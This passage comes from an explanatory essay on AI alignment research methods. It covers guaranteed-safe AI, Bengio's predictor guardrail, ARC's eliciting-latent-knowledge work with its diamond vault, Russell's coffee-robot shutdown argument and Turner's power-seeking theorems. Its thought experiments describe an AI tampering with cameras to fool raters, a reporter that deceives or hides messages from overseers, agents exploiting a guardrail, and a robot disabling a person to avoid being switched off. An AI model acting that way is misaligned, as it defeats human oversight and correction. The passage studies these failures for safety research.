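That would make the intrinsic cost a crux for LeCun, though this is Byrnes's claim rather than LeCun's. LeCun again presented the design as safe and steerable in a later talk, and he is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, according to LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions*. From the outside, the disagreement appears unchanged.

### Proofs about a model of the world

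*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and others, starts from the desired guarantee and describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's surroundings behave, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach.

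Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump for a patient whose blood glucose is 10 mmol/L. The specification requires that glucose not fall below 4. According to the world model, each unit of insulin lowers it by between 1 and 3. The verifier can approve two units, because in the worst case glucose falls by 6, to 4. It can't approve three, even though three might be the best dose for a patient whose body responds weakly. Dalrymple and his co-authors recommend this kind of caution, with a world model that covers every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, includes too many possibilities rather than too few.

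Suppose the patient takes two units and goes for a run, which lowers glucose by another 2. Glucose could then fall to 2. The proof contains no mistake, but the world model left out exercise.

How much of the world the model must describe depends on the specification and on how people will use the AI. The model for an insulin pump must cover insulin, food and exercise, but not politics. An AI that runs a company or does scientific research is much harder to model, because its actions can affect people in almost any way. Its specification is also harder to write, because nobody has a line of code for "do not harm anyone" as they do for "glucose must not fall below 4".

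Karnofsky raised both problems in 2012, when he criticised the Singularity Institute's hope of proving that an AI's goals were good. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof, because the formal definition of safety might be wrong or the AI's picture of the world might be flawed. These correspond to the specification and the world model in the new design.

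Yudkowsky's answer also works as a defence of the new design. He agreed that safety depends mostly on proving the right thing, but asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many capable people would miss something. He argued that human values have finite complexity and that the traps, though subtle, are limited in number. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the task is impossible, but it doesn't include an estimate of how long the task would take. Yudkowsky said he would be fairly relaxed if people had two hundred years and no penalty for wrong guesses.

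Cryptography offers some evidence about how such guarantees fail. A commenter on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* noted that attackers can break an encryption scheme even after a hundred researchers have checked the proof that it is secure. The proof may treat the computer as an ideal machine that performs each step instantly. A real computer takes slightly longer over some steps than others and gives off heat and radio waves, all of which an attacker can use to work out the secret key. Cryptographers' models leave out important details like these even though the systems they study are far simpler than the world an AI would act in.

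The proofs are still useful, because when someone breaks a proven scheme, researchers know that an assumption must be false and can look for it, much as Carey did with the off-switch theorem. Developers can use that method safely if they can survive the first failure, as they probably can with most pumps but not with an AI that could take over.

### A predictor with no goals of its own

In 2025 Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a design that comes close to a plan for the prediction function that had worried Tallinn. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses these theories to answer questions. The system is meant to explain what it observes, not to act on the world or please anyone. Both parts have to represent their uncertainty.

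Ideally, it would weigh every theory by how well the evidence supports it:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{data}) = \sum_i P(\text{answer} \mid \text{theory}_i)\,P(\text{theory}_i \mid \text{data}).$$

Suppose a theory with 90 per cent support implies that a new chemical is harmless, and one with 10 per cent support implies that it kills half of the people exposed to it. The system would estimate an exposed person's chance of dying at 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, whereas a system that used only the better-supported theory would classify the chemical as harmless.

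Bengio hopes such a predictor can serve as a guardrail for AI agents. The agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system blocks it if that probability is too high. In the terms of Dalrymple's design, the predictor supplies both the world model and a kind of verifier. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to build the predictor.

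This is more specific than Karnofsky's version, in which the predictor was just a human-quality method running on better hardware. Researchers can measure a trained system against the formula, which also explains why the system might be more cautious than a person with one favourite theory. But the formula leaves a good deal undefined. There are too many theories to add up, so a neural network has to approximate the sum, and an error in the approximation could hide the one theory that predicts a disaster.

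The objections to tool AI also apply to this design. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI's theories may describe the world in terms that don't match ours, and a guardrail must identify "harm" in whatever terms its theories use. Tallinn's loop is also a problem, because anyone who obtains a good predictor can build an agent around it. This is more a reason to control who gets the predictor than an argument against the design.

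Bengio uses the predictor as a guardrail. If developers train an agent against it, the agent may learn to exploit it, as models in the debate experiments did with a fixed judge. Developers would therefore need to test the predictor on the questions an agent has been rewarded for bringing to it, where it could fail even if it is accurate on ordinary questions.

### Whether the remaining problem is any smaller

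Designers can reasonably reply that an undefined component is a research task, not a refutation, since large engineering projects start with parts that nobody yet knows how to build. Byrnes largely accepts this about the intrinsic cost. He works on the question full time, thinks a solution probably exists, and has invited LeCun to help. He guesses that describing the corresponding part of the human brain would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, though nobody knows what those lines are.

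He objects to the order of the work. He compares LeCun's paper to a plan for bioengineering a new intelligent species in which a few vague sentences cover whether the species will care about people. He thinks most people would want the rest of the project to stop until someone had answered that question. A designer who expects human-level AI to be decades away, or expects to fix its motives along the way, has less reason to stop. They then disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether early mistakes will be recoverable, and a diagram can't resolve either question.

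A reader of Byrnes's critique asked whether the part LeCun had left out was basically the whole alignment problem. Byrnes agreed that LeCun's paper had made no progress on alignment. But he thought the architecture still mattered to his own work, because it let him assume that the world model is separate from the part that judges plans, and that developers know where each is stored. Developers could then examine or change one without touching the other.

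The reader doubted that the labels would stay accurate. Unless the developers actively prevent it, the actor might develop its own small world model and values during training, and some of the planning might end up in the world model. If so, a diagram is useful for safety only to the extent that the trained system matches it. Byrnes thought such failures were unlikely in this kind of system and worried more about an AI whose parts all work as labelled but which plans to harm people anyway.

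In 2025 Byrnes put the same question to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, who had gone a step further than LeCun. They described future AIs that learn mainly from their own experience, with a reward that adapts to the user. As Byrnes understood the proposal, a small learning system inside the reward function uses the user's feedback to weight measurements such as the user's body mass index or a company's profits. He argued that a clever method of choosing among these measurements doesn't help if a powerful AI would do harm by pursuing any mix of them. He asked Silver to write pseudocode for a reward function that Silver thought would work, so that others could look for flaws.

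This suggests testing a blueprint by whether its undefined part is easier to build or check than the original problem. The insulin pump passes, because doctors can measure how patients respond and engineers can state the limit exactly. The intrinsic cost does not pass yet, because writing code that makes the AI kind is about as hard as fulfilling the original request. Silver and Sutton's version replaces that request with a choice among measurements, which is easier to build, but there may be no safe option among them.

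Parts that pass separately must also work together. If the insulin pump's developers allow for exercise that could lower glucose by another 6, their model becomes more realistic, but the verifier can no longer approve any insulin. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about amplification, that each answer to one difficulty seemed to make another worse.

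## Alternating proposals with stories of how they fail

Byrnes asked for pseudocode so that others could look for flaws in it. In 2021 Christiano described a research method that consists mostly of this exchange between proposer and critic, often with one person playing both parts. The critic has to be specific too, because an objection must be a failure story, a plausible sequence of events by which the design leads to harm.

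Christiano wanted a training algorithm that never produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. It also had to be competitive, which means that it couldn't cost much more than training an AI without such protection. He rejected an algorithm if he could tell any plausible failure story about it, however unlikely. His procedure was roughly this:

1. Propose an algorithm that avoids the failures found so far.
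2. Look for a plausible story in which it still goes badly wrong.
3. If no story comes to mind, add detail to the algorithm, which makes flaws easier to find.
4. If one does, add detail to the story, in case it contradicts itself or known facts.
5. If the story survives, go back to step 1.

He thought working on the worst case might be easier than predicting what usually happens. One failure story is enough to reject an algorithm, whereas finding out how trained networks typically behave takes experiments. He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50 per cent. If he failed, he expected to be left with a few simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable, which he would have considered a kind of success.

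### A failure story that contradicted itself

Christiano started with plain human feedback. An AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that hacks the cameras to show something better than any real outcome. Amplification would give the raters AI assistants, but the AI's knowledge of events off camera might be in a form that nobody can split into parts for the assistants.

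He then considered imitative generalisation. Ordinary training searches for a network that predicts the data, and people can't read the result. Imitative generalisation searches for a set of facts, $z$, that people could learn and use to make the predictions themselves. In a simple version, it maximises

$$\log P(z) + \log P(\text{data} \mid \text{people who believe } z),$$

where the first term measures how plausible the facts look and the second how well people predict with them. Christiano hoped that people who had learned these facts could also tell whether someone had hacked a camera.

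In his failure story, the best set of facts describes only atoms, along with a rule for reading the camera's data off them. Explaining which atoms make up a person or a camera would add facts without improving the predictions. If the explanation made the set 20 bits less plausible, the search would leave it out. People could then predict every pixel without knowing what had happened.

Christiano's story of how imitative generalisation could fail stopped making sense when he added detail. The computer is part of the world it has to predict, and it can't run an atom-by-atom simulation that includes itself. For a moment, imitative generalisation still seemed viable.

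But he soon fixed the story. Any real AI must use shortcuts, but these could still be lower-level than human concepts, or simply alien to them. The explanation linking the two would again add work without any benefit. So the algorithm still failed with the added detail, but the detail showed that the objection didn't depend on atoms, only on the AI's concepts not matching people's.

### The diamond and the camera

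*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), made that mismatch its central problem. It describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a vault. Its predictor works out what the camera will show after each sequence of actions, and the AI chooses a sequence whose video looks good to people. Some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must in some sense know this, or it couldn't predict the video correctly.

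The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would get all of these right. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's internal state into human terms. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video, so it is wrong whenever the video would fool a person.

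The report presents the research as a game. A builder proposes ways to train the translator, and a breaker describes a case in which training could produce the simulator instead. To win a round, the breaker has to argue that the AI understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong.

In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault and try to fool an observer, then trains the reporter on the operator's answers. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer will fail in training. The breaker then proposes a reporter that simulates an extremely thorough person who checks all 100. This reporter passes training, but it will still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

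The builder then penalises complicated reporters, because a simulator must contain a whole model of how people think, whereas a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. The breaker points out that the model of human thinking stays the same size as the predictor gets bigger, while the dictionary keeps growing. If that model takes a billion bits to write down, the penalty favours the simulator once the dictionary takes two billion.

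Another penalty depends on how much of its computation the predictor must finish before the reporter can answer. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, but a simulator needs the finished video. The breaker describes a robber who first fixes the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is fixed, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether it will be stolen. A reporter that answers as soon as either the belief or the outcome is settled finishes sooner than the translator, and says that the diamond is safe.

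A penalty on the reporter's own computing time was harder to defeat. The breaker's reply works only if thinking like a person takes little enough computation, and Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a training set that would make it take a lot. They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 toward a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

### What the public contest added

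The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited other people to play the builder. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals in January and February 2022 and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC gave prizes to proposals that survived every counterexample it had listed so far, but it had a new counterexample for each family of winners.

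One winner proposed making the reporter continuous by penalising sudden changes in its answers between similar situations. Suppose a robber puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so a person would notice nothing. A translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way, while a simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC answered that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can completely change what it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would also jump.

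The most popular winning idea rewards the reporter for answers that help a second AI do a task. ARC replied that the reporter could hide messages to the second AI in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon.

ARC was surprised by how many submissions explored ideas it had already considered. This suggests that its researchers had found most of the obvious ideas, though the entrants all started from the same report, which may have led them in the same direction. Many of the counterexamples share the assumption that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. A sceptic can focus on that assumption instead of answering every story separately.

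### Who decides what is plausible

One reader liked the method but thought a general objection could rule out any algorithm. Because designers can't foresee every situation, the AI may learn a rule that works in all the situations they considered but fails disastrously in one they didn't.

Christiano said that this was basically where he starts. He then asks what the rule is, what the new situation is, and why together they lead the AI to kill people. He drops the story if the answers contradict each other, or if training would more readily produce a different rule. He limits the number of questions because nobody can specify a model's billion parameters one by one. The reader agreed that this was reasonable, but didn't expect to be able to reproduce Christiano's judgement about when to stop.

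ARC had the same difficulty in judging its contest. It gave prizes to proposals that it could defeat only by making a further pessimistic assumption about the world, and honourable mentions to some that it could defeat with simpler tricks. It had to decide which assumptions counted as new, and acknowledged making many fuzzy judgement calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Turner and Armstrong did not need a judge, because anyone could calculate whether a helper robot escaped the penalty on side effects.

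Two people who use failure stories to settle a disagreement need to agree in advance on what counts as plausible. Otherwise the builder can dismiss any story as far-fetched, and the breaker can keep offering vaguer ones. Christiano compared this to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into exact definitions. He admitted that theorists usually have more rigorous counterexamples, because they can write out every point and line of a graph on which an algorithm fails, but nobody can write out every detail of a story about the world.

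Others object that the imagined AIs are unrealistic. The predictor in the diamond example reasons with a tidy network of probabilities, and no trained model is that simple. Christiano replied that real models probably do some reasoning of this kind, and that he knew of no alignment method that works because a model is messy. He doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning will work on complicated reasoning. This is a good argument against trusting an algorithm that fails in a simple case. But it doesn't show that the algorithm would probably fail in practice, and Christiano didn't claim that it would. Someone who expects typical training to turn out well can accept all of the counterexamples and remain optimistic.

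### Whether every proposal avoids the hard part

The pessimists had a different complaint. In 2022, Soares argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that most research, including this work, avoids what he saw as the central difficulty, the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities outrun its alignment.

Soares gave two reasons why a reporter would stop working after the sharp turn. The AI might gain its new abilities outside training, much as people built up technology through culture after their genes had largely stopped changing, so further training might not correct the reporter quickly enough. The AI's concepts might also become unreadable. He imagined scientists who learn to decode what mammals see by scanning their brains throughout evolution, then find their tools useless when one species starts doing abstract mathematics. A reporter that did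 keep up would have gone through the sharp turn too, and developers would need some way to keep it honest. Soares wrote these criticisms as conversations with imaginary researchers and apologised in advance for any views he had misrepresented.

Christiano answered that he often thought about how an AI could gain abilities outside training. It might, for example, search internally for better strategies or work out how to improve its own thinking. He thought some of these were real problems, but none looked fatal to his approach. He found Soares's account too vague to use, and asked what the AI would be computing when the reporter failed.

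Another reader supplied a story of roughly this kind. A language model with fixed parameters could write notes, test the ideas in them, and use the results to write better instructions for itself. It could become much more capable this way, and the reporter could fail to keep up. This story makes at least part of Soares's worry specific enough for a builder to work on.

Wentworth raised the deeper objection that describing the difficulty concretely and accurately may itself be the hard part. If so, researchers who work only on failures they can describe will miss the difficulty. He thought they should look for a pattern across the failures of many strategies and act on it before they can state it exactly.

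Christiano said that he was also looking for patterns, and that by "concrete" he meant specific examples to discuss, not a formal definition. But he didn't think the sharp left turn came from a pattern of failures, because existing strategies all fail in more basic ways first. He compared Soares to someone who tells a cryptographer not to bother fixing a known attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard. He accepted that a good argument that plans will fail, without any way to describe the failure, would be a problem for his method, but he hadn't seen one.

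Christiano says clearly what would change his mind, but it's hard to see how Soares could provide it without either describing a failure, which the method could then handle, or asking Christiano to trust his intuition. The exchange had no visible effect on their disagreement about the sharp left turn.

### Programs for an unlimited computer

MIRI had its own test of whether people understood a problem. In 2015 Soares, writing for MIRI, illustrated it by asking how anyone would program a computer the size of Jupiter to pursue the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. He answered that nobody knew.

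The article *unbounded analysis* calls this the "Can I write code yet?" test and illustrates it with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because one move doesn't follow from another by necessity, as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how to play perfectly by searching through every possible continuation. Unlike Poe, Shannon knew what a chess program had to do, even though no computer could finish that search and it took another 47 years for a machine to beat the world champion.

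The diamond program fails the test because it needs a model of the world in which it can find the diamonds. AIXI doesn't help, because it doesn't identify which parts of the programs it considers represent carbon atoms. The diamond program would also have to keep track of diamonds after learning that atoms are made of smaller particles. MIRI and ARC therefore arrived at much the same problem, and both used diamonds as an example.

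Their standards still differ, because MIRI ignored how much computation a solution would need, while Christiano insisted on counting it. One proposal in the ARC report was to have AI assistants help people do enough science to understand whatever the predictor knows. The breaker answered that this might take far more computation than training the predictor. That wouldn't matter on a Jupiter-sized computer. MIRI's test can show that people don't know how to solve a problem even in principle, but an algorithm that passes it may be useless to a company with competitors.

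Assuming unlimited computing power also makes it easy to avoid the hard part of a problem. MIRI wanted to understand how an AI could safely design its own successor. One solution is for the AI to simulate its successor exactly, but it would have to be bigger than the successor, so each generation would be weaker than the last. Another mistake is to give the confusing part a symbol and never say how to calculate it. The article treats a paper being too easy to write as a warning sign of both mistakes.

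Soares and Yudkowsky later came to feel that their own alignment research had failed, and they knew of no new direction promising enough for them to pursue.

### From the diamond to random networks

The Alignment Research Center has also moved on from the reporter. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault example with a different approach. If developers understood why the predictor normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond, they might be able to notice when it makes that prediction for an unusual reason, such as a hacked camera.

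By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had mostly put this work on hold. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Mike Winer writes that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He can't explain how it would work, and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

By 2025 ARC had adopted a narrower goal, which *competing with sampling* presents as more concrete than ARC's earlier ones. Developers normally estimate a network's average behavior by running it on many random inputs. ARC wants to calculate that average from the network's internal workings instead, at least as accurately for the same amount of computation. This matters most for disasters too rare to show up in random tests.

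Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for one simple type of network. They keep track of the averages at each layer, how the values vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve, and use these to calculate the same quantities for the next layer. For a network of width $n$ and a typical error of $\varepsilon$, the costs grow like

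$$\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ for sampling and } \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ for their method,}$$

provided that the depth is fixed and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. In tests on networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, their method was sometimes more than 100 times as accurate as sampling, measured by squared error.

These networks were untrained, with random weights. A trained network contains structure that the method doesn't account for, and ARC hopes to detect that structure as training adds it. Winer says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC also has little idea yet how to define the behaviour it wants to reward.

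The plan to watch training addresses a difficulty that also came up in the 2022 contest. Some entrants had proposed recognising a human simulator by looking for signs of human-like reasoning inside it. ARC answered that the simulator could be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could find any. If a finished model's reasoning can be hidden this way, developers have to observe the model while it learns, and the new plan made this a requirement in response to ARC's counterexample.

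The Alignment Research Center has also changed its contests. It is running one with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random networks. Judges can measure how far each estimate is from the right answer, which is much easier than deciding whether a failure story is plausible. Other researchers have kept working on the original problem, and Friedl et al. (2026) have defined it formally.

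Christiano has returned to run ARC after advising governments and AI developers. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its work as a backup, because he thinks there is a 20–30 per cent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. ARC is betting that everything a network does has an explanation, which he considers very likely, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. His 2021 estimate of 25–50 per cent was for a different goal and had no deadline, so the two are not directly comparable.

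After five years, the method has produced neither an algorithm that survives its own test nor a proof that none exists. It has made the problem much clearer and led ARC to a smaller one on which it can measure progress. Christiano now thinks most alignment research should aim at scientific understanding, which he says he underrated in 2016 when he was focused on developing new methods. He also expects that if ARC's current bet is wrong, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

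## When a worked model misleads

Simplifying a problem enough to solve it may remove the part that people disagree about. For example, the Alignment Research Center can measure its progress on random networks, but people worry about trained ones.

### A robot that fetches coffee

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published a short opinion piece arguing that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They argued that intelligence does not produce such a drive any more than horns do. Russell took the other side in the public argument that followed online.

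Russell offered a decision problem small enough to solve in your head. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person may, with some small probability $p$, switch the robot off first, but the robot has a button that switches off the person. If fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1, the robot's expected reward is $1-p$ if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so the best policy is to press it, however small $p$ is. The robot needs no hatred, love of power or survival instinct. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation.

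Nobody found a mistake in the calculation. Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect each other. In the model, this adds a penalty $c$ for pressing the button, so the robot presses it only if $p$ is greater than $c$. Russell replied that he had solved the problem as he had defined it, and that 2 + 2 is still 4 even though changing one of the 2s to a 3 would change the answer. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch, and Russell pointed out that this was one of the things he wanted to prevent.

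LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people smart enough to build a superintelligent machine are stupid enough to give it such a goal without safeguards. He compared this to building cars without brakes. If developers subtracted a penalty for harming the person that was as large as the value of the coffee, the robot would never press the button. LeCun added that the robot would stop caring about its survival once it had delivered the coffee. He also said that developers could correct its goal when they saw bad behaviour, and that a second machine built only to stop a rogue AI would beat it if both had similar computing power.

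So LeCun could accept every line of Russell's calculation. He and Russell disagreed about whether developers will choose the right penalties, or notice a missing one in time, and the model has no variable for that. (The digit-guessing game had a similar gap, because its honest player could always see the decisive pixels.)

Russell used real organisations as evidence about developers. Facebook had once maximised clicks and later stopped, and he took this to show that capable people do put the wrong goal into a powerful system. LeCun drew the opposite lesson, because the company had corrected the bad side effects after they appeared. Russell then cited fossil fuel companies, which maximise profit. He said they had started planning for global warming five decades earlier and had outwitted everyone who tried to restrain them.

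The best defence of the coffee robot is that it addressed what LeCun and Zador had actually published. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a machine without a drive to dominate won't try to dominate anyone. The example also led LeCun to state his assumptions. Late in the exchange, he listed points on which he and Russell perhaps agreed: nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed goal, so people must be able to change an AI's goal, and must do so when bad effects emerge. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system with enough power to threaten humanity and a bad goal that nobody can change.

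The dispute had shifted to an assumption about developers. Turner, who annotated the exchange in detail, didn't think it had significantly changed anyone's mind. Byrnes later asked what code would go into LeCun's intrinsic cost, which was in effect a request for the missing safeguards.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner had spent that summer trying to prove instrumental convergence, the general idea behind the coffee robot. Agents with very different goals may seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. He wasn't ready when the argument broke out, and later wrote that he had wished he were months ahead. Turner, Smith and colleagues released a first version of the theorems that December in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), and later made them more general.

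Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a hallway that leads to two rooms, and it stays forever in whichever room it picks. It is patient, so only where it ends up matters. The three possible endings, being switched off or staying in one of the two rooms, are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the robot, in some order.

| Off | Room A | Room B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
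| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Hallway |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Hallway |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Hallway |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Hallway |

The hallway is better than switching off in four of the six arrangements. If the hallway led to 99 rooms, switching off would be best in only one in 100 arrangements.

The proof pairs each row in which switching off is best with a row in which the hallway is best, by swapping the values of "off" and room A. Different rows turn into different rows (here the first becomes the third and the second becomes the fourth), so the hallway is best in at least as many rows as switching off is. Turner and colleagues proved this for any environment in which the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, given some conditions on how the two sets connect. In these environments, at least as many rearrangements of any set of rewards favour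 the action with more options as favour the other.

They define the power of a position $s$ as how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

$V^*_R$ is the total reward the best policy collects, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current position, which the agent can't affect, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2 and the hallway has a power of 2/3, because the best of two random numbers is 2/3 on average.

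The theorems are not true by definition, since Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which the move that gains more power is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" states its limits. Its theorems cover agents that act optimally and can observe everything, but the paper notes that trained systems rarely act optimally and that most real tasks hide some information. Its count treats every arrangement of rewards alike, although developers try to choose good ones. The paper says its results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent AI will seek power, but it includes the conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

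People nevertheless used the theorems in the wider argument. The philosopher Thorstad writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that a growing number of theorists turned to formal proofs because informal arguments for power-seeking had failed to persuade people. Most of the later theorems build on Turner's model.

One of Thorstad's three objections is that the argument for catastrophe depends on AI systems wanting enough power to disempower humanity permanently, while the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent might do both to save the whales, for example, without wanting that much power.

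Another uses an imaginary place called Dreamland. Developers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where the AI does things like count sheep. The AI can never leave this network. With ten such states and two rooms, the best final place is in Dreamland in ten out of 12 arrangements. The same kind of counting implies that most goals now favour harmlessness, and that developers could make an AI safe by adding more harmless states. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would value the ten states alike because they are nearly the same. Thorstad is very sympathetic to this reply. But if the number of states doesn't matter in Dreamland, it is hard to see why it should matter that shutdown is only one state.

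He also denies that shuffling an agent's values shows much about how it will behave. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If you swap those two values, he becomes a robber, and if you add blackmail and murder to the list, most orderings put a crime first. That doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random.

This last objection seems the strongest, though it doesn't show that AI is safe. Much of the disagreement is about whether training gives an AI decent values as reliably as a good upbringing does. As evidence that it might, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave good moral reasons. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a much more capable agent would do.

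Ngo had objected on different grounds years earlier, in an online exchange with Turner. He thought that studying optimal policies would mislead people about the systems they can build, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be absurdly complex and need infinite computing power. Turner compared his model to the physicist's spherical cow, a crude simplification to which you can add the important details later. Ngo replied that the model was more like a cow of infinite weight, which would swallow the space around it instead of rolling downhill.

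Turner later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been right and he had been wrong. He called not listening a serious error that had made his work much less impactful. In May 2023 he also put a warning at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post about the theorems. He still thought the post's narrow technical claims were correct, but considered it "practically irrelevant to alignment".

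Turner had come to believe he had misunderstood what reward does. In his model, the reward function is the agent's goal, but in real training, reward is a signal that adjusts a network's parameters. The resulting system may end up pursuing something other than reward, so one can't count the goals an AI might have by counting reward functions. He still thought the theorems showed something interesting about agents that plan towards goals they represent internally.

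This is unusually good evidence of a changed mind, because Turner gave his reasons and was conceding a point against his own work. No one had found an error in the proofs. They are still a good answer to anyone who thinks people would expect power-seeking only if they confused machines with people. Their precise conditions also helped Thorstad construct Dreamland, which would have been much harder against the verbal argument.

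### What a single layer can't compute

People can also treat a correct result about a simple system as a verdict on a whole approach. A famous example in AI involves the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight that is adjusted during training, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise.

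Such a network can't compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To get all four cases right, the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ would have to satisfy these conditions:

- With both inputs 0, the total must not exceed the threshold, so $0 \le \theta$.
- With only the first input on, $w_1 > \theta$.
- With only the second input on, $w_2 > \theta$.
- With both on, $w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$.

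Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ isn't negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training can't find any that do.

One more layer solves the problem. One unit fires when at least one input is on, and another fires when both are on. A third unit fires when the first does and the second doesn't.

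In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this kind for harder tasks. One task was telling whether the number of active inputs is odd, which for two inputs is exclusive or. They also suspected, but did not prove, that adding more layers would not help. Anyone could wire up the three units above by hand, but researchers lacked a good way to train networks with several layers on tasks where nobody knew the right weights. The proof for a single layer had no bearing on whether they would find such a method.

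Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examined how the proofs became so influential. According to the official history, Minsky and Papert showed that further progress with neural networks was impossible and that researchers had to abandon the approach. Olazaran argues that this reading was a product of the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach based on explicit rules and symbols, which was then establishing its own funding and authority. Researchers in the area had considerable room to interpret the results differently.

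The strongest evidence for this is that people rewrote the official history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s, even though the theorems had not changed. The theorems therefore can't have been what forced the earlier conclusion. Funding also mattered. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* notes that Olazaran quotes a US Navy research official, Marvin Denicoff, on how much more support symbolic AI received from the defence agency ARPA than Rosenblatt received from the Navy.

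In his essay *One AI or Many?*, Papert describes the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, in which he was given a part. He had an obvious reason to play down that part, and he admits he was not a neutral observer.

The proof itself is not to blame. It showed exactly what a single layer lacked, and it is short enough for anyone to see which assumption to drop. Turner and Armstrong were more careful in the dispute over side effects, treating each counterexample as a refutation of one formula. Goldhaber was also careful when he declined to treat a relay of hurried programmers as a test of what copies of a model could do.

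### Details that make a story feel likelier

Detail is the main attraction of a worked design, and of the failure stories that critics tell about one. It makes a claim easier to check, but it can also make the claim seem more probable. That is a mistake, because each added detail is one more thing that has to be true. For any two events,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B).$$

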